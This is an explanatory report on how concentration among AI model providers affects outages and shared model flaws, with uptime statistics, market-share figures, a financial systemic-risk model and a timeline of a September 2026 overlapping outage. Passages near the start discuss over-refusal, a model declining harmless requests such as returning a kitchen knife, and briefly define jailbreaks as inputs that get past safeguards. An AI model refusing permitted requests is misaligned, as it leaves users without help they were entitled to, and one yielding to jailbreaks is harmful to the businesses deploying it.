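# Outages and shared model flaws: how AI provider concentration affects each

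## What is the difference between an AI service that stops and one that goes wrong?

Businesses that use large language models, the AI systems that read and write text, mostly rent them from companies called providers. The customer's software sends text over the internet to a model on the provider's computers, then shows the model's reply to a shopper, files it in a database or acts on it. Each product or process that a customer builds on the model is a deployment. Many deployments are now agents, programs that carry out several steps on their own from a single instruction. A handful of providers serve most of this market. Provider concentration is the degree to which deployments depend on few providers.

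An AI service can stop working, or it can keep running and give wrong answers. Suppose a retailer's agent answers 50 refund questions an hour, day and night. If the model returns errors for two hours, 100 questions are affected. Shoppers see an apology, some of them telephone, and the retailer's staff know about the problem within minutes. Now suppose the model keeps answering promptly and confidently, but for two weeks it sometimes tells shoppers they have 60 days to return goods when the shop allows 30. The agent handles 16,800 questions in that time, so even if only one answer in a hundred is wrong, it misinforms 168 people. Nobody has a reason to investigate until a shopper tries to return something on, say, day 45.

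An AI service that stops has an availability failure, meaning it does not answer or answers too late to be useful. One that goes wrong has an integrity failure, meaning it answers but the content is wrong, biased, unsafe or under someone else's influence. Both terms come from information security. The US federal statute on the subject, available on govinfo, defines availability as "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information" and integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". The statute's third property, confidentiality, concerns who may see information, so it is relevant to leaks rather than to this distinction.

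The term "availability" applies easily to AI services. "Integrity" has to be broadened, because its legal definition is about tampering, and a language model can misstate a refund policy without anyone having tampered with it. Security specialists who work on AI have already widened the term. Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goal, and defines an integrity violation as an attack that causes incorrect output, regardless of the state of the stored data. This definition still assumes an attacker, but the harm to a customer is much the same without one, so integrity failure here also includes bad updates and flaws that date from the model's training.

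### Timing, content and who notices

Dependability engineering has a finer scheme than this pair. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, count as a failure any event in which the delivered service departs from correct service, and they then describe it from several angles:

- **Domain.** In a content failure the information is wrong. In a timing failure it comes too early or too late. When both go wrong at once, the service may simply halt.
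- **Detectability.** A signalled failure comes with a warning, from some mechanism that checks the service; an unsignalled one does not. The mechanism can itself fail, by raising a false alarm or by missing a real fault.
- **Consistency.** A consistent failure looks the same to every user. In an inconsistent one, users see different faults, and some of them may see correct service.

They also grade failures by severity, from minor to catastrophic, but they leave the levels to each application.

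Avižienis and colleagues use some terms differently from most people today. Engineers now tend to call a wrong result that no software flags a silent failure. The 2004 paper calls it an unsignalled failure and reserves "silent" for a service that delivers nothing at all. It also counts any period of incorrect service as an "outage", even if the output is fluent, and defines availability as readiness for *correct* service. The refund agent would therefore count as unavailable for the full two weeks of its failure. From here on, these terms have their narrower everyday senses. The drawback is that a status page that counts only error messages would show those two weeks as unbroken uptime.

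The table shows where five familiar problems with AI services fit in the scheme. Three of them need definitions. Over-refusal occurs when a model declines harmless requests. A silent model change occurs when a provider alters the model behind an unchanged name without telling customers. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should prevent.

| Case | Timing or content | Signalled? | Same for all users? | Kind of failure |
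|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total outage | Both: the service halts | Usually, by an error code | Yes | Availability |
| Slow responses | Timing | Only if the customer's software sets a time limit | No, it varies with load and with each customer's deadline | Availability, past the deadline |
| Over-refusal | Content | To a human reader, yes; to software, often not | No, it varies with the subject | Arguable |
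| Silent model change | Mostly content | No | No, some deployments may improve | Integrity, where answers get worse |
| Successful jailbreak | Content | No | No, it follows one user's input | Integrity, with a reservation |

An outage is easy to classify, and so is a slow response once someone has decided how long a delay is acceptable. A 20-second wait ruins a phone conversation but makes no difference to a program that sorts invoices overnight, so the same slowdown can be a failure for one customer and not for another.

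Over-refusal is harder to classify. A shopper who asks how to return a kitchen knife and gets a polite refusal is left without help, so the effect looks like an availability failure. But the reply arrives on time and in the right format, and the retailer's software logs a success unless the interface marks refusals. The cause also lies in the model, so trying again an hour later will probably not help. On balance, over-refusal belongs with integrity failures because the fault is in the reply's content, even though the user experiences it as a stoppage.

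A silent model change is not in itself a failure. Avižienis and colleagues (2004) distinguish a fault (the cause) from an error (the faulty internal state that results) and a failure (the point at which the error reaches the user). They also treat maintenance as a form of development, so a bad update is a development fault introduced while the system was in use. Whether it becomes a failure depends on what each customer needs. For example, terser answers may please programmers but break a program that expects full sentences. Few customers have a written specification for such behavior, and without one the provider and the customer can honestly disagree about whether anything failed. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

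In the jailbreak, the person who typed the hostile input got what they wanted, and the retailer suffered because its agent wrote something appalling under the shop's logo. Vassilev lists misuse, meaning deliberate circumvention of restrictions that the system's owner has imposed, as an attacker's goal separate from integrity violation. That is a reasonable way to classify attackers, but when classifying services, a jailbreak fits the definition of an integrity failure well enough, because the service has given an answer containing content it should not. The label matters less than how the failure happens. An outside input can do harm only where the system already has a vulnerability, as Avižienis and colleagues point out, and every deployment on the same model starts with the same vulnerabilities.

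### What can be concentrated

Concentration can arise at the model provider, at the host, or at the gateway if the customer uses one. The host is the company or site whose computers run the model, and it may be the provider itself or a cloud company. A gateway is routing software that accepts requests in one format and forwards them to whichever model the customer has chosen, sometimes with failover, an automatic switch when the first choice does not respond. Vercel, a web-infrastructure company, and OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models, both run gateways.

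Failures travel up this chain because a system can use one service while providing another. In the terms of the 2004 paper, a failure in one system is an external fault for the system above it. A power cut at the host, for example, causes a timeout at the provider, then an error code at the gateway, then an error message on the retailer's website.

The layers differ in the kind of trouble they tend to cause:

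- Trouble at the host mostly surfaces as a stoppage or a slowdown, although a host that runs a model with the wrong settings can change its answers too.
- A flaw in the model surfaces as bad content, whichever host runs it.
- Routing software can cause either kind. It can go down and cut its customers off from every model behind it, or it can send requests to a model that the customer did not expect.

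Concentration at one layer, such as data centres, is a poor guide to concentration at another, such as models. Two rival retailers may choose different providers whose models run in the same data centre, so a fire there could interrupt service to both. A third retailer may buy one open-weight model (a model whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can run it) from three separate hosts. This spreads the risk of a fire, but any flaw in the model would be present at all three hosts.

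Each of these can involve common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate systems fail together. Avižienis and colleagues define it slightly differently, as failure that results from similar errors, meaning errors that the available checks cannot tell apart. Related faults, which share a cause, generally produce such errors. They explain that running a computation on several identical units guards against broken hardware, assuming parts break independently, but not against a reproducible design flaw, because every unit has the flaw. Guarding against design flaws requires units with separate designs. Whether two providers' models are separate enough for failover, or for a vote among several models, is an empirical question.

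A monoculture is a population of deployments or decision-makers that all rely on the same model or algorithm. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single crop variety. Monoculture is an ongoing condition that makes common-mode failures possible. It differs from provider concentration because a dominant provider may sell many different models, and many small hosts may all run the same open-weight model.

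### How use divides among providers in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI receive most of what businesses spend on models through programming interfaces. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), by Menlo Ventures, puts Anthropic's share at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%, so the top two's combined share rose from 67% to 86%. Menlo is a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, which affects the figure at least a little. Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at large companies while they were still forecasting their 2026 budgets. That survey gave OpenAI about 56%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Some of the gap is probably due to timing, since Anthropic was growing fast, but each investor's figures also put its own company first.

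Payment records are a better check. Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bills, tracks what share of its business customers pay each AI provider. In October 2026, 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, while 56.8% paid for some AI product (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). The Decoder reports in *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) that Anthropic passed OpenAI only in April, with 34.4% against 32.3%, and that Ramp's customers are mostly American.

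These shares overlap, because a business can pay more than one provider. If 56.8% pay any provider, at least 28.6% pay both Anthropic and OpenAI (44.8 plus 40.6, minus 56.8), which is about half of all paying businesses. A business that pays both may still have no backup for either, because its engineers may write code with one provider's model while its support desk uses the other's. Businesses that use platforms serving many developers' models mostly use them in addition to the two large providers. Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that 5.8% of AI-buying businesses used such platforms, and that 96.4% of those also used OpenAI or Anthropic.

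The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis notes in FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) that Ramp's count misses free tools, AI features inside other software, and how intensively businesses use what they buy. Missing the AI features inside other software matters most for concentration, because a retailer that buys a ready-made support product may depend entirely on Anthropic or OpenAI without paying either of them, and perhaps without knowing it. Spending shares have a different bias. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses bring in 80% of the two companies' revenue, so spending shares describe a small group of heavy users far better than the ordinary customer.

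Shares also depend heavily on whether they are measured by spending or by tokens, the short pieces of text that models process and providers bill for. In Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), Anthropic received 65% of July's spending through the gateway but handled 30% of the tokens, because its tokens cost 4.4 times the average of everyone else's. In August, open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens for 14% of the spending, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. These figures cover one gateway's customers, not the whole market, but they show how much a provider's share can differ from a model's. Anthropic had 64% of the gateway's spending that month, and its model Opus 5 had 22.5%. An outage across all of Anthropic would have affected the whole 64%, while a flaw found only in Opus 5 would have affected about a third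 of that.

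## Do large AI providers go down less often than the alternatives?

The published evidence does not settle whether large AI providers go down less often than the alternatives, because there is too little data on the alternatives. A large provider can afford protections that a small host, or a retailer running a model on its own server, cannot. These protections work well against many ordinary faults. Even so, Anthropic, the largest provider by business spending in Menlo's figures, has reported more downtime than big companies usually accept from a supplier.

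### What spare capacity can and cannot do

A large provider can run the same model at several sites, keep engineers on call overnight, and use software that automatically restarts a broken machine or routes requests around it. It also spends proportionally less on spare hardware. To survive the loss of one of its two sites, a company must be able to carry its whole load on the other, so it has to buy twice the hardware that load requires. A company with ten sites needs only about 11% extra to survive the loss of one.

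Cloud companies usually divide a region into zones, which are data centres with separate power and networking. Suppose a service in one zone works 99.9% of the time, so it is down for about 8.8 hours a year. If the service runs in two zones that fail independently, and either can carry the full load, the chance that both are down at a given moment is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Yearly downtime then falls to about 32 seconds.

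Cloud companies promise much less than that. The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's financial-markets regulator, quoted Google Cloud's regional target in 2021 as 99.99%, which allows 53 minutes a year. That is a tenth of the single zone's downtime but a hundred times what independence predicts. A target is not a measurement, and a company may set one cautiously. Still, a small amount of shared trouble is enough to produce a gap of this size. Let *p* be the fraction of time each zone is down and *q* the share of that downtime that comes from causes hitting both zones at once. Both zones are then down for roughly

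*qp* + ((1 − *q*)*p*)²

of the time. With *p* at 0.001 and *q* at just one-tenth, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.0000008. Availability is back to about 99.99%, and shared causes make up more than 99% of the remaining downtime. A third zone would shrink only the second term.

Typical shared causes are a faulty update sent to every zone, a broken network setting, or a failure in a login system that all the zones use. Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) describes an incident that looks like the last of these. For 78 minutes on 28 April 2026, people could not reach the claude.ai chatbot, and requests to the programming interface (API) ran into authentication errors (failures in checking who is making the request). Anthropic listed six affected services, including its version for governments. Extra copies of the model would not have helped requests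 that failed at that step.

### Where size adds trouble

Large providers also face problems that a small operator mostly avoids. Their customers tend to be busy at the same hours, so demand arrives in surges. Large models run on accelerators, specialised chips such as GPUs that are expensive and scarce, so a provider cannot keep many idle for surges. A single control system may also decide, for every customer, where requests go and which version of the software runs.

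*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), by Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu of Microsoft, examined all 156 high-severity incidents on one of the company's model-serving platforms between April and June 2025. Failures of the inference engine, the software that loads a model and computes its answers, caused about 60%. Infrastructure faults such as bad machines caused 20%, wrongly configured models 16% and operational errors 4%. Timeouts and exhausted resources made up more than two-thirds of the engine failures, or about four in ten of all incidents, a pattern one would expect if accelerators were in short supply. Another Microsoft study, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), found that infrastructure was the leading cause, though the two studies may draw the line between infrastructure and engine failures differently.

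Some of the 156-incident data supports the case for scale. Automatic monitoring caught 74% of the incidents before any customer reported them, and 96% affected a single endpoint, the address through which customers reach one deployed model. Automatic recovery did less than its reputation suggests:

- Steering traffic to a healthy endpoint resolved 7 of the incidents.
- Restarting machines or moving work between them resolved 14.
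- Engineers wrote an urgent code or configuration change for 44.
- In 75 cases they took no action beyond watching, often because the fault cleared by itself.

Even the first two methods were only partly automatic, and Ranganathan and colleagues describe spare GPU capacity as the limiting factor in moving work off bad machines. A quarter of the incidents in April took more than about 32 hours to mitigate, and a quarter of those in May took more than 49 hours. Most incidents affected only one endpoint, so these durations do not measure downtime for the whole platform, and the paper gives no overall uptime rate.

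### How often the services stop

The most careful outside count is *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025). It covers every outage and incident report that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI published on their status pages through August 2024, for eight services. Average availability ranged from 99.59% for Character.AI to 99.94% for OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models. That is about 36 hours of downtime a year for Character.AI and 5 for the Playground. The median incident lasted about an hour, and more than 90% ended within ten hours.

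These percentages make the providers look slightly better because Chu and colleagues, like OpenAI, count a minute of partial outage, which affects a minority of users, as 0.3 of a minute. Anthropic's API had 1,675 minutes of outage over 14 months, all partial, which count as 502. Its availability is 99.92% with this discount and about 99.72% without it. The discount makes sense for summarising the experience of all customers, but a retailer affected by every outage would have lost all 1,675 minutes.

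Whether ChatGPT or Claude fails less often depends on whether the median or mean time between failures is used. Chu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT fails less often but takes longer to recover. ChatGPT's median time between failures was longer, at 2.04 days versus 1.74 for Claude, but its mean was shorter, at 4.01 days versus 4.79, because Claude had a few long periods without failures.

They also conclude that providers protect effectively against faults, since the AI services failed every 4 to 40 days on average, while single computers in other large systems failed every 6 to 24 hours. This is reasonable evidence that redundancy works. However, the same comparison gives 6.6 days between failures of an entire large system, and five of the eight AI services failed more often than that.

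How far a failure spreads within a company depends on more than its size. Chu and colleagues studied three Anthropic services and four OpenAI services, and found that about 72% of Anthropic's incidents hit all three, while only 8% of OpenAI's hit all four. They attribute this to weaker separation between Anthropic's services, possibly because the two companies used different clouds.

They report no correlation in outages between providers. Their counts suggest some correlation, however, since ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days when Claude did (24%), compared with about 11% of days overall. But seven days is a small number, and OpenAI and Anthropic both had more incidents on weekdays, which would produce some correlation even if their systems shared nothing.

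The study's data ended more than two years ago, and the providers' newer figures vary a good deal. The table combines uptime percentages from two copies of OpenAI's status page, OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026), and two of Anthropic's, from June (Anthropic (2026)) and August (Anthropic (2026)). Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) gives a figure for April, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives figures from both companies' pages on the same day in September. The hours in parentheses are the equivalent downtime over 90 days.

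| Period of about 90 days ending | OpenAI API | ChatGPT | Claude API | claude.ai | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February 2025 | 99.55% (9.7 h) | 99.31% (14.9 h) | – | – | OpenAI |
| March 2026 | 99.99% (0.2 h) | 99.91% (1.9 h) | – | – | OpenAI |
| Late April 2026 | – | – | 99.05% (20.5 h) | – | Uptime Institute |
| 10 June 2026 | – | – | 99.17% (17.9 h) | 98.82% (25.5 h) | Anthropic |
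| 26 August 2026 | – | – | 99.46% (11.7 h) | 99.36% (13.8 h) | Anthropic |
| 4 September 2026 | 99.94% (1.3 h) | 99.64% (7.8 h) | 99.5% (10.8 h) | 99.4% (13.0 h) | Notebookcheck |

Only the last row compares the two companies over the same period. Anthropic's API was down for about eight times as long as OpenAI's. The refund agent that answers 50 questions an hour would leave 540 questions unanswered in a quarter on Anthropic's API and 65 on OpenAI's. Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, calls Anthropic's April figure substandard for enterprise use.

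Each company decides what to record as an outage, and OpenAI cautions that its percentages combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error. If Anthropic still discounts partial outages as Chu and colleagues describe, its 10.8 hours of reported downtime could represent up to 36 hours in which some customers had trouble.

Incident counts can suggest a very different level of reliability than minutes of downtime do. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026), compiled by a company that tracks status pages, lists 311 incidents at OpenAI between April and mid-November 2026. In July, at least one incident was open 58% of the time. Yet OpenAI reported 99.64% uptime for ChatGPT over a 90-day period that included all of July. Both figures can be correct because an incident may involve only a faulty billing page, and companies often leave incidents open while they check a repair. Counts also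 vary widely from month to month. Pingoru (2026) lists 44 incidents for Claude.ai in July and 9 in September, so either month alone would give a misleading impression of Anthropic's reliability.

According to NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Down?*, ChatGPT conversations failed more often than usual on three days in November. The failures affected users on the free and cheapest plans on the 18th, paying users of GPT-6 on the 23rd, and a range of personal and business subscribers on the 25th. OpenAI had not given a cause for the failures on the 25th when the article appeared.

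On 30 November, errors affected ChatGPT conversations, its Work product and voice mode. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 30 November 2026* (2026) put the duration at 52 minutes, measured until the status returned to normal. APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage on Nov 30, 2026* (2026) recorded the same incident as a 25-minute partial outage, measured until OpenAI applied a fix.

Three more incidents occurred on 1 December. The first lasted 46 minutes and affected only the pages where customers check their API usage, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 1 December 2026* (2026). The second began at 14:44 UTC and disrupted conversations and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In the evening, chats and a ChatGPT feature called Dots ran poorly for 55 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow. Schenck (2026), in *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT service disruption. Here's what's happening*, reports that OpenAI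 quickly found a possible cause and deployed a fix.

That makes five days with incidents in two weeks, though none of the incidents appears to have been a total outage. A much longer disruption in October left some people unable to use ChatGPT on their phones for more than a day and a half, according to International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?*.

### Why user reports do not measure uptime

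Ookla runs Downdetector, a website where people report that a service is not working. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) gives the main results of Ookla's analysis of American reports on four AI products and two cloud companies over 471 days, from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. Ookla counted a major disruption for each day a service received more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot together had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2. A date on which two products had major disruptions counts twice, so the 51 are about 14% of a possible 360 service-days.

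The increase is probably partly real, since Anthropic's own figures for spring 2026 were poor. But defining a major disruption as ten times the median day's reports exaggerates Claude's share. Claude received almost no reports in early 2025 and settled into a steady flow only from mid-July. If the first 195 of the 471 days were all nearly empty, the median is roughly the 41st-quietest of the 276 days after mid-July. So the bar for Claude was ten times a quiet day, rather than ten times a typical day, as it would be for a service with steady use. A product could clear that bar more often just by gaining users, without becoming less reliable.

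ChatGPT's score has the opposite problem. ChatGPT had four of the five days with the most reports in the data, including about 68,000 on 2 December 2025, but it has so many users that its median is high, and only a very large spike can exceed ten times that median. The services therefore cannot be ranked from these figures.

Even with a better threshold, Downdetector reports would not measure uptime. Uptime is the fraction of time, or of requests, for which a service works, so measuring it requires knowing how many requests succeeded. Downdetector collects only complaints, and their number depends on how many people use the service, whether they are awake, and whether they think to visit the site. A failure that stops an agent from processing invoices at 3 a.m. may go unreported.

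People also misjudge what is broken. The models kept working during the first incident of 1 December, but International Business Times reported that more than 80% of the complaints were about ChatGPT.

Users also can't tell where a fault began. Ookla's data includes failures in October 2025 at Amazon's DynamoDB database and Microsoft's Front Door traffic service, which both disrupted products built on those clouds. Ookla's analyst Luke Kehoe argues, in Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), that businesses using AI take on the cloud company's risk as well as the AI provider's. Complaints still give early warning, since providers can be slow to update their status pages, as some were on 3 September 2026.

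### Smaller hosts and a customer's own server

*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines failures that occur when people run open-weight models themselves. The study began with 5,302 issues posted on the GitHub pages of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen before late April 2025. Keyword searches and two rounds of manual review narrowed these to 705 confirmed failures. The program crashed in 61.1% of them, froze in 2.7% and behaved incorrectly in 33.9%. Many of the cases of incorrect behavior were integrity failures, so running a model oneself does not eliminate that kind of problem either.

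Most of the failures had little to do with the models, and the causes were much the same for all three model families. Faults in the surrounding software and hardware, such as incompatible versions, caused 45.7% of the failures, and users' own settings caused 25.4%. A second server therefore gives a small operator limited protection, because an incompatible update will stop both machines if they run the same software.

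We can't calculate uptime from the 705 failures, because the reports don't measure downtime and nobody knows how many deployments were running without trouble while these users were posting. Many of the failures happened during installation or fine-tuning (further training on the user's own data), before there was a service to interrupt. A company with experienced engineers may also fix its problems without posting about them.

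Anthropic's 99.5% uptime allows 10.8 hours of downtime in 90 days. A retailer whose only server fails once in that time would have to repair it faster than that to beat Anthropic's API, and within 78 minutes to match OpenAI's 99.94%. If the server fails at six on a Friday evening and is not running again until nine on Monday morning, it is down for 63 hours, and uptime for the quarter falls to 97.1%. For a small business, having someone on call at weekends may matter more than the choice of hardware.

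Smaller commercial hosts fall between these cases. Cerebras, a chip company that also serves open-weight models, had 27 outages totalling 64 hours and 22 minutes after 11 January 2025, according to Pingoru's *Cerebras Outage History* (2026). If the period ends with the latest listed outage, on 3 June 2026, uptime was about 99.5%, close to that of Anthropic's API in September. But Cerebras chooses what to put on its status page, and the total counts partial outages in full.

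The large providers' own figures are slight evidence that crowded services do worse. On 26 August 2026, Anthropic reported 100.0% uptime for the government version of Claude and 99.36% for claude.ai. In March, OpenAI reported 100% for the service it runs under FedRAMP, the US government's security-approval programme for cloud products, and 99.91% for ChatGPT. The government services may do better because they have a lighter load and change more slowly, or their faults may go unnoticed more often because they have fewer users.

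None of this evidence is a like-for-like comparison. Chu and colleagues excluded self-hosted models, and Yu and colleagues had no record of how long any system ran without failing. A fair test would send identical requests every minute for several months to the same open-weight model at a large host, at a small host and on a customer's own server. It would apply one rule for what counts as a late or missing reply.

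## Can a more reliable provider still leave more customers down at once?

A more reliable provider can still leave more customers down at once, because uptime measures each customer's lost time separately. A retailer can use a 99.9% uptime figure to estimate how many hours it will lose in a year, but not whether its competitors will lose the same hours. Twenty shops that each run their own server will mostly go down on different days. If all twenty move to one provider that fails half as often, each shop loses less time than before, but every failure stops all twenty at once.

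Simultaneous outages do more harm than scattered ones when the provider's customers can fill in for one another. Shops can book with another courier if one courier company's booking agent stops, but they cannot book with anyone if every courier's agent stops at once. For twenty unrelated shops answering refund questions, simultaneous outages are hardly worse than scattered ones, since the number of unanswered questions is the same.

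Finance is more like the courier case. *Cloud outsourcing and financial stability risks* (Asensio, Bouveret and Harris, 2021), written for the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), models what happens when financial firms move time-critical software to a few cloud companies. Its main example is the central counterparty, an institution that stands between the buyers and sellers of securities and collects collateral from both. If several of its clearing members (the firms that deal with it directly) cannot post collateral at the same time, the counterparty may have to liquidate their positions, possibly at fire-sale prices.

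### The outage model

The model runs in one-hour steps, and at each step a firm is either working or down. A working firm has a fixed chance λ, the incident rate, of failing in the next hour, and a firm that is down has a fixed chance μ, the repair rate, of recovering. This is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one, so an outage that has lasted six hours is no more likely to end in the next hour than one that has just begun.

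Over a long period, failures and recoveries must balance. If *D* is the share of time a firm is down, then (1 − *D*)λ = *D*μ, which gives

*D* = λ / (λ + μ)

Clearing members do not publish their outages, so Asensio and colleagues estimated the members' outage rates from outages that ten central counterparties disclosed. For cloud providers, they used Google Cloud's reported outages from 2016 to 2020, averaged over 16 service areas. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's rounded rates.

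| | Incident rate, per hour | Repair rate, per hour | Average length of an outage | Share of time down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm running its own system | 0.18% | 78% | 1.3 hours | 0.23% |
| Cloud provider | 0.056% | 24% | 4.2 hours | 0.23% |

The cloud provider fails about a third as often as a firm does but takes about three times as long to recover, so a firm loses about 20 hours a year either way. Asensio and colleagues assume that cloud providers are down less time than firms and consider their data consistent with this, but the rounded rates show no real advantage. They also left out Google Cloud observations with no outages, which probably makes the cloud look a little worse than it was.

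### Twenty firms at a given moment

Suppose there are 20 clearing members, and a systemic event means at least three are down together. The article's input table has five providers and a threshold of four firms, but its text uses four providers and a threshold of three. The example below follows the text. Its results are new calculations from the rounded rates, not figures from the article.

If each firm runs its own system and they fail independently, the chance that three particular firms are all down is 0.0023³, or about 1.2 in 100 million. There are 1,140 ways to choose three firms out of 20. Multiplying these numbers and adjusting for the other 17 firms gives about 1.35 in 100,000.

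If four providers serve five firms each, an outage at any one provider takes down five firms, which is past the threshold. The chance that at least one provider is down is 1 − (1 − 0.0023)⁴, or about 0.9 in 100.

In the last case, every firm has an instant backup at a second provider, with each provider's clients spread evenly over the other three. One provider's failure then stops no firms. If two providers fail at once, the only firms that stop are the three or four that use one as their main supplier and the other as their backup. There are six possible pairs, so the chance of two providers being down at once is about 6 × 0.0023², or 3 in 100,000.

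| Arrangement | Chance that three or more firms are down | Average time per year |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm on its own system | 1.35 in 100,000 | 7 minutes |
| Four providers with five firms each | 0.9 in 100 | 80 hours |
| Four providers, each firm with an independent backup | 3 in 100,000 | 17 minutes |

Without backup, the 20 firms together lose about 400 hours a year whether or not they share providers. Sharing only changes how many of them are down at once.

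Firms that share providers can be down together for longer than firms on their own systems, even if the providers are much more reliable. If each of the four providers had a tenth of the downtime, three or more firms would still be down together for about 8 hours a year, compared with 7 minutes for firms on their own systems. At 99.99% uptime, which OpenAI reported for its API in March 2026, they would be down together for 3.5 hours. To match the 7 minutes, each provider would need about 99.9997% uptime, or less than two minutes of downtime a year.

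The threshold matters a lot, though. If a single provider served all 20 firms, outages would cross the three-firm threshold for only 20 hours a year, not 80, because one company could fail instead of four. But 20 firms would be down in each of those hours rather than five. A count of systemic events can therefore fall as concentration gets worse, and anyone using this kind of model has to decide how much worse 20 simultaneous failures are than five.

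### How long the outage lasts

Asensio and colleagues also consider systemic events in which the same three firms are down together for at least two hours. They find that outsourcing to the cloud makes such an event around a thousand times more likely, and that a backup provider brings the risk back to roughly the level of firms on their own systems. The thousandfold figure is hard to reproduce. The worked example gives a ratio of nearly 700 with no minimum duration, and requiring a second hour should raise it to almost 50,000, because three firms that each have a 78% chance of recovering will rarely all stay down. Asensio and colleagues say they are not offering accurate point estimates, so the thousandfold figure is best treated as a sign that the effect is very large.

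Asensio and colleagues then try a minimum outage length of eight hours, about the length of a trading day. Three independent firms almost never stay down together that long, so a cloud provider would need perfect reliability to match them. To get a usable target, they give the firms the cloud's slower repair rate. The provider can meet that target by doubling its repair rate, but not by halving its incident rate.

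The reason is that the chance of an outage continuing is multiplied every hour. At an hourly repair rate of 24%, about 15% of outages reach an eighth hour (0.76⁷). At 48%, only about 1% do (0.52⁷). Doubling the repair rate therefore prevents more than nine in ten of these long outages, while halving the incident rate prevents half. This advantage shrinks as the deadline gets shorter. If one hour of simultaneous failure is already systemic, doubling the repair rate only offsets a doubling of the incident rate, and a provider of a live phone agent gains little from promising repairs by the evening.

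Asensio and colleagues are open about the model's weaknesses:

- Firms on their own systems fail independently in the model. In reality an attacker could hit several at once, or they could all install the same bad update. The assumption understates the risk without the cloud and so overstates how much the cloud adds.
- When a provider fails, all its clients fail. Real outages are often local, as most of the serious incidents on Microsoft's model-serving platform were.
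- The disclosed data give total downtime per quarter, not the length of each outage, so nobody can check whether very long outages are more common than the model allows.
- Providers fail independently of one another. If they share weaknesses, backup protects less.

The first two push the estimate for shared providers up relative to the baseline. Correcting them could shrink the ratio by a large factor, but only an enormous correction would reverse the result. Langton (2022), in *Cloud outsourcing poses systemic risk*, reports that the fuller 2022 version of the paper keeps the same conclusion, that overall risk falls only if cloud providers are "significantly more resilient than firms". VoxEU's *Systemic consequences of outsourcing to the cloud* argues, without equations, that outsourcing improves stability in the short and medium term but makes catastrophes more likely.

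The benefit of having a backup provider depends on providers failing independently, but in September 2026, three rival AI companies had outages on the same morning.

### 3 September 2026

The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and which many reports still call xAI. The table's start times for Claude and Grok come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, and the length of Grok's outage comes from eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. The companies' own updates come from Pulsetic's copies of their status entries, *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). OpenAI's account of its routing error comes from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

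| Time (UTC) | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 13:23 | Anthropic | Errors rise on several Claude models |
| 13:30 | SpaceXAI | Grok fails on the web, on phones and through its API |
| 13:41 | Anthropic | Engineers report that they know the cause |
| 14:43 | OpenAI | A routing error starts to block some ChatGPT and Codex users |
| 14:58 | OpenAI | The status page shows an incident |
| 15:17 | OpenAI | Engineers put a fix in place |
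| 15:25 | Anthropic | Only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still have trouble |
| 15:50 | OpenAI | The status page shows the mitigation |
| 16:16 | Anthropic | The errors end |
| 16:55 | OpenAI | The company closes the incident |
| About 17:07 | SpaceXAI | Grok recovers |

All three had problems at the same time for at least the 34 minutes between OpenAI's routing error and its fix, and for about an hour and a half if OpenAI's problems lasted until Claude recovered. ChatGPT's outage was the shortest and got the most attention, with more than 340,000 Downdetector reports, according to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

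It is doubtful whether Google's Gemini should count as a fourth. Users complained about it that morning, but Google never reported a general outage (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*). Google did acknowledge a partial fault with newly created API keys.

OpenAI listed 15 components of ChatGPT and four of its coding agent, Codex, as affected, but did not list its API. A retailer's refund agent that switched from Claude to OpenAI's API would probably have kept working, while an employee who switched from the Claude app to the ChatGPT app might have found both broken.

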